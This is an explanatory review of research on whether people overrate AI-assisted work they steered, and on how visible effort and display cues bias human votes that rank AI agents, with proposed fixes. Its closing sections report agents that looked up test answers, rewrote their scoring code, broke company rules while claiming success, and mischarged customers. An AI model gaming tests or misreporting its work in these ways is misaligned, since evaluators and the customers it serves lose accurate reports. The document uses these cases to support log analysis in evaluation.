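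## Do people overrate AI work that they helped to produce?

People tend to overvalue ordinary things they helped to make. They probably overvalue some AI work in the same way, but the evidence on AI is thin. People seem to value an AI-made result more when they put more work into it, but less than a similar thing they made without AI. The studies cover images, product designs and short texts, not long sessions with AI agents.

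### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

In three of their four experiments, Norton and colleagues asked people to bid for an object, then drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the object at the drawn price, so people had no reason to bid more or less than the object was worth to them.

The first experiment had 52 participants. Those who had assembled a plain storage box bid an average of $0.78 for it, while those who had only inspected an identical finished box bid $0.48. The builders also liked their boxes more (3.81 out of 7, compared with 2.50).

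In the second experiment, with 106 people, builders folded a paper crane or frog and bid 23 cents for it. Other people bid 5 cents for the same origami and 27 cents for pieces by experienced folders. A further 14 builders bid 19 cents for their own origami and guessed that the average student would bid 21 cents for it. They seem to have expected other people to share their opinion, so they may not simply have been fond of their own work.

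The third experiment put 118 people in pairs and had them bid against each other for their own small Lego set and their partner's:

| What people did with their own set | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received it ready-built | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only people who built their sets and left them intact bid significantly more for their own than for someone else's. In the last experiment, with 39 people, those who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, compared with $0.59 from those who had to stop two steps before the end.

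Norton and colleagues conclude that labor adds value only when it succeeds. Their unfinished-box experiment is weaker support for this than it looks. Nobody in it received a ready-made box, so it can't show whether unfinished work added no value or just less than finished work. The people who stopped early may also have bid less because they would have had to finish the box themselves.

### How well has the effect held up?

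Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) found the IKEA effect again in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*. The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis in Pelled's (2023) dissertation, *When labor leads to persuasion*. Across 45 studies, making or customizing a product raised how much people valued it by an average of 0.57 standard deviations.

Studies that find large effects are easier to publish, and Pelled found signs of this bias. A standard correction reduced the average effect to 0.38. At that size, a randomly chosen builder would value the product more than a randomly chosen non-builder about 61% of the time. The effect is real but modest, and the results varied widely between studies.

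The average was 0.63 for digital products that people had customized and 0.29 for those they had not, though the margin of error for the lower figure just included zero. Pelled did not correct either figure for publication bias. A report that a councillor has steered is a customized digital product, so the higher figure seems the better guide. But some of that 0.63 may reflect a better fit to what people wanted rather than overrating.

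### Do makers think their work is better?

A bid measures what a thing is worth to its maker, which can differ from how good the maker thinks it is. In *Work More, Then Feel More*, Jiga-Boy, Toma and Corneille (2014) asked about quality directly, surveying 139 PhD students who were waiting for a journal's decision on a manuscript. Students who thought they had put in more effort also rated their manuscripts as more original, complex and well written. Each extra point of effort on a 7-point scale was associated with a quality rating 0.20 points higher.

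This is only a correlation, and working harder on a manuscript may well improve it. Nobody else rated the manuscripts, so the survey can't show whether the people who worked harder overrated theirs.

A second study by Jiga-Boy and colleagues dealt with this problem. They asked 35 students to write a slogan for an energy drink. Some had to take their time, come up with as many slogans as possible and choose one. The others had to work quickly and settle for their first idea. Then 24 independent judges rated all the slogans on the same questions:

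| Who rated the slogans | Slogans written with more effort | Slogans written with less effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their makers | 4.84 | 3.95 | 0.89 |
| Independent judges | 2.54 | 2.48 | 0.06 |

If the judges were right, about 0.83 of the 0.89 points was inflation. That estimate is very uncertain, because the difference between the makers' ratings was barely statistically significant. The instructions may also have contributed, because the high-effort group was told that the advertising agency valued careful ideas.

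Makers who had hardly tried still rated their slogans about 1.5 points higher than the judges did, so most of the gap between makers and judges existed even when makers put in little effort. Some of the gap may have arisen because the judges could compare 35 slogans, while each maker rated only one.

Pelled's own experiments suggest that people can put a higher price on something they made without thinking it is better. Participants either assembled short texts about health habits from statements they were given or just read the finished texts. In the first two experiments, with students, those who assembled a text put a higher price on the editing work but didn't rate the text as better. In the third, with a broader sample, they rated the text higher as well. The program used in the first two experiments had rejected some arrangements that seemed correct, which may have frustrated people.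 Someone whose agent keeps misunderstanding reasonable instructions might react similarly.

### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is that people justify their past effort by deciding that the result was worth it. That alone doesn't explain the Lego results, because people who built a set and then took it apart did the most work but bid much less than those who left theirs intact.

Mochon, Norton and Ariely argue that finishing something makes people feel competent, and that they value the object partly as proof of that competence. This account explains why completion matters. It also implies that help from an AI should weaken the effect, because the user has less to be proud of.

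The third explanation is psychological ownership, the feeling that a product is one's own. Among the 13 studies in Pelled's meta-analysis that measured this feeling, those in which making the product increased it more also found a larger effect on how much people valued the product. Sarstedt and colleagues also favor this explanation. Pelled suggests that effort may matter only because it creates a sense of ownership. If so, a user could become attached to an agent's report after contributing one good idea and very little work.

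These explanations can all be partly right, but they make different predictions about a user who works with an agent:

| Explanation | User delegates everything | User steers for an hour and gets a report | User steers for an hour and gets nothing usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying effort | Little inflation | More inflation the harder the hour felt | Some inflation, so that the hour doesn't seem wasted |
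| Feeling competent | Little inflation | Inflation if the user takes credit for the result | No inflation, and perhaps a lower rating |
| Ownership | Little, unless the idea feels like the user's own | More inflation if the report contains the user's choices | Little inflation, because there is nothing to own |

### Experiments on work made with AI

Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024), in *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, tested the IKEA effect on images that people created with an AI. Their 174 participants in Germany valued the images more when more human effort had gone into them. This is the most direct evidence that the effect can occur when people work with AI, though the extra effort may also have brought the images closer to what participants had in mind.

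In *The Impact of Generative AI on Consumer Valuation in User-Design*, Pflanzer and Spann (2025) found that people who designed a product with a generative AI tool valued their designs less than people who used a traditional tool, apparently because they felt less of an accomplishment they could credit to themselves. This supports the competence explanation, but like the evidence on gratitude, it rests on a mediation analysis.

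The two results are compatible. Mehler and colleagues compared larger and smaller amounts of human work, both with AI involved, whereas Pflanzer and Spann compared working with AI to working without it.

#### Does more prompting help?

Studies of prompting have mostly measured how much people feel they own the output, not how highly they value it. Joshi and Vogel (2024) reasoned that a longer prompt takes more time and energy and puts more of the writer's own details into the text. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people feel more ownership of an AI-written short story when they have written a longer prompt. It also tested two deliberately laborious interface controls, one of them a submit button that people had to hold down, and found that they led people to write longer prompts and feel more ownership. The extra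 ownership could come from the labor, from the story containing more of their ideas, or from both.

People may not need to contribute much to AI-produced work to feel that it is theirs. In the writing tasks in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants who relied heavily on AI drafts and often made only small edits still reported a sense of ownership and satisfaction.

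Handing the whole job to an AI seems to have the opposite effect. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of personal goals that an AI had written for them, even though those goals scored higher on a standard checklist for well-formed goals. They were also less likely to act on the AI-written goals later, and the loss of ownership accounted for about a third of that difference. So a user who delegates everything might undervalue good work.

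#### Trusting a system one has shaped

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) comes closest to studying people who correct an AI and then have to decide whether to trust it. Twelve people in the UK helped design an AI that would answer questions about home energy as they would. Each reviewed a description of themselves, corrected it and tested the AI in an interview planned to last an hour. Most came to think it represented them well, and some felt it put their preferences better than they could.

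Fell then gave the people and their AIs the same survey. The match between their answers was mixed, and the AIs' answers were more decisive and more alike than the people's. Fell calls participation a possible "overtrust engine", because it can build trust while hiding errors.

That is a plausible reading, but everyone in the study received an AI they had helped to shape, so the study can't show how much of the trust came from taking part. Many people lack settled views on energy tariffs, and the interview that shaped the AI may have changed their views too. The systems also only answered questions, unlike AI agents.

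### How much effort does working with an agent feel like?

If people become attached to work because of the effort they felt, an hour of working with an AI should create less attachment than an hour of working alone. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 836 people who did short tasks either alone or with a chatbot. Completion times did not differ overall, but people who used the chatbot rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a 7-point scale. In more than 70% of the interactions, they sent only one message.

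A larger set of studies by the same team, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), found almost the same difference, with average reported effort falling from 2.36 to 1.74. If the scale starts at 1, effort above the minimum fell by nearly half. But when people could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 versus 1.99). They may have turned to AI for the tasks they found hardest.

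All these tasks were simple, so the results apply more to quick delegation than to hours of correcting an agent. Someone who rejects three outlines and tracks down missing sources may feel they have worked hard, and could overrate the report as a result. Asking the user to approve a plan could create some of the same attachment with much less work from the user, and could also improve the report.

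The Lego and storage-box results suggest that the extra value will mostly disappear if the agent fails, but they don't show that it turns into a penalty. People who took their Lego apart still bid slightly more for it than others bid for a ready-built set, though the bids were for different sets. The better evidence for a penalty comes from recommendation programs, where people's own effort lowered their opinion of the program.

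Users judge failure by what they notice. A councillor who gets a complete, well-organized bus report will probably feel that the hour's work succeeded, even if the cost figures are wrong. The effect could therefore raise users' ratings of work with hidden mistakes, but not their ratings of an agent that visibly crashes.

The user may also rate the report and the agent differently. After an hour of corrections, the councillor might think the report is excellent and the agent is poor, taking credit for everything good in the report. The councillor's rating of the report would then be inflated, but the rating of the agent might not be.

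### Users and outside raters

Outside raters have no labor of their own to justify or be proud of. But they may not know what the user needed, so some of the gap between their ratings and the user's can arise because the work suits the user's needs, not because the user overrates it.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, show how poorly users' opinions of a model can match the quality of the work they produce with it. They had 162 people work with one of six language models on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny acronyms. GPT-5, itself one of the six models, scored the finished work. Participants rated how useful and intelligent their model seemed before and after the session.

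The scores for the work did not significantly predict how those two opinions changed (coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11). Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted the changes much better (0.47 and 0.50), and so did the increase in their confidence in doing the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36).

The link with confidence fits the competence explanation, but people who enjoyed the session might have answered all of these questions more positively. They were also rating the model, not their own work, so this isn't a direct test of the IKEA effect. The findings do suggest that users' ratings of their own sessions can be a poor substitute for an outside check of the results.

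Overrating should be less of a problem in votes on sites such as Search Arena, even though the voters are users, because each voter has put the same work into both answers. The risk is greater when someone spends an hour working with one agent and then rates only that agent, or compares its report with one from an agent they never steered.

No experiment appears to have compared users' ratings of work they steered an agent to produce with other people's ratings of the same work. Such an experiment could use the simple design of the origami experiment, provided that the outside raters know what the user needed.

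## How large are these effects on ratings of AI agents, and how can evaluators remove them?

The measured effects on ratings of AI answers range from small to very large, but no study appears to have measured the effect of showing an agent's tool calls. Evaluators can remove some of the influence of visible work by hiding that work from the people who rate the results. Someone still has to read the agent's logs, because an agent can reach a good result by cheating or taking dangerous steps.

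### One scale for the main results

The table shows how much each feature multiplies the odds of winning. For example, if a feature multiplies the odds by 1.5, even odds become 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance of winning.

| Feature | Where | Odds multiplied by | Chance in an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more irrelevant citations | Search Arena | 1.3 | 57% |
| One standard deviation more irrelevant or contradicting citations | SciArena (researchers) | 0.9 | 46% |
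| One standard deviation more length | Search Arena | 1.4 | 58% |
| A pause of 9 seconds instead of 2 | Online experiment | 1.4 | 58% |
| Streaming instead of appearing at once | compar:IA | 3.2 | 76% |

The last figure is the odds of winning for texts when they streamed (57/43) divided by the odds for the same texts when they appeared all at once (29/71). That ratio equals about 200 Elo points, more than the 178 points between the first and last of the twelve systems on the Search Arena leaderboard.

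The rows aren't strictly comparable. Streaming is either on or off, while the citation and length effects are measured per standard deviation, which is an arbitrary amount. An answer would need over four standard deviations more irrelevant citations to gain as much as it would from streaming. The citation and length figures are also only correlations, whereas the streaming comparison kept the text the same. The pause figure comes from ratings of thoughtfulness, and a reader can find an answer thoughtful and still vote against it.

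The streaming effect is especially uncertain evidence of how raters respond to an agent's tool calls. Streaming may win votes because it makes text easier to read, but a log of searches doesn't make a report easier to read.

### When would the worse agent win?

Suppose agent A completes 80% of its tasks and agent B completes 70%, but B shows more work. If their successes are independent, both succeed in 56% of head-to-head comparisons and both fail in 6%. A alone succeeds in 24%, and B alone in 14%.

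Suppose also that voters always choose the successful agent when only one succeeds, and otherwise judge by appearances. They then judge 62% of the contests by appearances. B already has 14% of the votes, so to win a majority, its visible work must earn it more than 36 of those 62 points, or about 58% of the contests judged by appearances.

Voters often won't notice that an agent has failed. If they notice a share d of the time that only one agent succeeded, and go by appearances the rest of the time, the share B needs is:

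50% + d × (A's success rate − B's success rate) / (2 × share of contests that appearances decide)

In one of the small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 65% of an agent's wrong answers when they had a checklist of requirements and 39% when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps. The table uses these two rates as plausible values of d.

| How often voters notice that only one agent succeeded | Contests that appearances decide | Share of those contests B needs |
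|---|---|---|
| Always | 62% | 58% |
| 65% of the time | 75% | 54% |
| 39% of the time | 85% | 52% |

A credit of 58% is slightly more than the advantage associated with one standard deviation more irrelevant citations, and 52% is about a third of that advantage. If visible work were worth as much as streaming, B would win about 61% of the votes even if voters noticed every failure.

As agents improve, appearances decide more contests because both agents usually succeed. If A succeeds on 95% of tasks and B on 90%, and their failures are independent, B can beat A overall by winning only 53% of the contests that appearances decide. This is true even if voters always notice when only one agent succeeded. Real agents also tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so appearances decide even more contests.

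Collecting more votes doesn't solve this, because it narrows the margin of error around a ranking that may be wrong. Votes can mislead even without any effort cues. In a synthetic example from *AnyRank* (2026), a system that scores 1 on 70% of tasks and 0 on the rest beats a system with an average score of 0.85 about 70% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry ranking puts the system with the lower average first, and more data makes that order look more certain. If developers also train models on such votes, the models may learn to produce whatever won them, including longer answers and busier displays. Zilinskas and colleagues warn of this incentive but couldn't measure its effect on quality. *Deep Research Comparator* suggests training agents on people's approval of individual steps, which could likewise reward steps that read well whether or not they help.

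### Hiding or standardizing the display

The simplest remedy is blind review, which Chinander and Schweitzer recommended for managers. Miroyan and colleagues used a version of it on a general-purpose chat site, where they compared a Google model that could search the web with the same model without search. They turned off the searching model's inline citations so that the citations wouldn't sway the votes.

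Overall, voters had no clear preference, with 143 votes for the searching model and 156 for the other. On factual questions, however, they significantly preferred the searching model. So people could recognize the benefit of searching where it should matter most, even without seeing citations. The study didn't repeat the contest with citations visible, so we can't tell how many votes the citations would have changed.

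Hiding citations often removes the easiest way to check an answer. For the bus report, it would make more sense to hide the running time and the list of searches but keep the links to the operator's accounts. Blind review also can't hide the length of the report.

Evaluators can also show every answer in the same way. Chen and colleagues suggest that arenas either do this or record how each answer appeared and adjust for the differences. Some differences may not need adjustment. Search Arena randomly showed answers in either the provider's own citation style or a standard one, and Miroyan and colleagues found that the choice of style had no significant effect on votes or rankings.

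Standardizing is harder for agents. On the site described in *Deep Research Comparator*, each agent's designers chose the text shown for each step, so people's approval of the steps partly reflected how well the designers had written that text. An evaluator could give every agent the same template, such as one line per search, but one agent might still show sixty lines and another six.

A uniform display can also hide how quickly an agent works, which users care about. An agent that delivers the bus report in two minutes offers a better service than one that takes forty minutes to write the same report. Chen and colleagues argue that delivery should count when ranking services but not when ranking texts. For services, they would also report how often users ask another question, since votes may not reflect the drawbacks of waiting.

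### Adjusting the votes afterwards

Arenas already adjust their rankings for length and formatting. Huang and colleagues report that the adjusted ranking has been the default on Arena.ai, the successor to Chatbot Arena, since May 2025. compar:IA also adjusts by default. The adjustment takes little work, can be applied to votes already cast, and doesn't change the display.

The adjustment can also change a ranking greatly. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. In a separate analysis of about 127,000 votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

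They then checked whether adjusted rankings agreed better with tests that don't depend on votes. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These drops could be due to chance, but the comparison provides no evidence that the adjustment made the ranking a better measure of capability. It also can't show whether the large moves of GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were justified, because neither was among the 38 models.

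Adjusting for length can also remove credit for real quality. If two bus reports are equally long, the adjustment deducts as much from one that includes the cost of charging stations as from one that repeats itself. Adjusting for tool calls could be worse, since extra searches may be the reason an agent's report is better.

A single deduction may also not suit every kind of use. On compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. People chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may not have caused the difference. Still, an average deduction for bold text would be too large for the longer conversations, which are more like an hour spent steering an agent.

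Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. This seems sensible because readers can tell from a large gap that a system's position depends heavily on presentation, although they can't tell which position is right.

### Checking a claim first

Chen and colleagues propose asking readers about a specific claim before asking for an overall rating, which could also reduce the effect of visible effort on ratings. Nobody appears to have tested whether this makes the later ratings more accurate. It might, because a rater who has just found a wrong cost figure can judge the work by that error rather than by the length of the search log.

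The closest evidence from agents comes from the test of the checklist by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. People caught errors at a higher rate with the checklist, but they spent an average of 525 seconds on each task, compared with about 390 seconds for the other two formats. Each format also had its own tasks, so easier tasks might explain the higher rate, and the researchers' later display based on the checklist barely improved accuracy. Giving raters arguments for and against an answer might also help. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers when they saw such arguments than when they saw a reasoning trace.

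If one of the 50 figures in the bus report is wrong, a rater who checks five at random will find it only 10% of the time. Checking the figures on which the decision depends would be better, but someone who understands bus budgets has to choose them. Raters who confirm one figure may also trust the other 49 too much.

### Scoring the process separately

An evaluator can also ask for separate scores for the result and the process, so raters can record that an agent seemed thorough without raising its score for the report. This may not be enough if the same raters see everything before giving either score, as in *Deep Research Comparator*. Using different raters for each score would solve this.

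People can find it hard to judge an agent's process. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people independently read 40 records of agents' runs and noted whether the agent had verified its work. Their agreement was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automatic detector did no better. It sometimes recorded a verification when an agent stuck in a loop had just repeated a call, so an agent could get credit for diligence when it was only stuck.

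A clearer display can help people understand what an agent did. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about a coding agent's runs, such as where an error had occurred. They were right 95% of the time with a redesigned view of the steps and 76% of the time with the ordinary log. The study didn't test whether the redesigned view also made people think better of the agent's code.

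Scoring agents on process can change which one looks best. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. It checked whether each agent had followed the company's rules, reported its data accurately and done what it claimed. Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's recorded successes involved a violation. Disqualifying those successes changed the models' ranking, and no model completed more than 24% of the tasks properly on all four attempts.

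The exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate because GPT-5 judged the violations and was also one of the three models tested. Cao and colleagues also examined 131 cases by hand and found some faults in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring rules.

### Who should read the logs?

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the best argument against hiding the process altogether. It collects cases in which logs showed something that the final score didn't. Some agents had looked up the answers to a test online, and others had changed the code that scored them. Customer service agents had refunded or charged people more than double the correct amount. Two very different failures can also get the same score, such as a small syntax error and the deletion of a whole branch of a company's code.

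Evaluators can also use logs to find scores that are too low. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including instructions that contradicted the expected answer. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that 13 agents solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the agents solved, on average, fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks on all five attempts. The size of the increase is less surprising because the team began its search with tasks that agents nearly always failed, but a test with that many faulty tasks is still a poor guide to what agents can do.

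According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the logs also showed that the instructions for an agent that came with the benchmark contained examples from the test. The evaluators discovered this only after they had finished running the agent.

How an agent succeeded matters more if the town wants to use it again. An agent that found a finished report for the same town and copied its figures may have nothing to copy next time. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point when they say that an evaluation should predict how an agent will behave in practice. If the councillor needs only one bus report and can confirm that it is correct, it is reasonable to count it as a success however the agent produced it.

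The log of a single run can contain millions of words or parts of words, so evaluators use AI models to search it, but those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues advise writing down exactly what counts as the behavior being searched for and comparing the model's labels with human ones. They think analyzing logs this way is still a better use of resources than running more tests. For rare and serious events, such as a deleted database, a person can check each case the model flags, so the main concern is that the model might miss one.

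Evaluators need logs to find out whether a score reflects real ability, whether a success is likely to happen again, why an agent failed, and whether it did anything unsafe. They can ask people which of two finished reports is more useful without showing them logs. Investigators discovered the cheating and faulty tests by looking for particular behaviors, which voters don't do when they watch searches scroll past.

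If the same people have to do both jobs, they could score the report first, then read the log and say whether they want to change the score and why. Their reasons would help separate real corrections, such as a lower score because a calculation failed, from what is probably inflation, such as a higher score because the agent "clearly put in a lot of work." No experiment appears to have tested this with AI agents, although it would need little more than existing reports and their logs.
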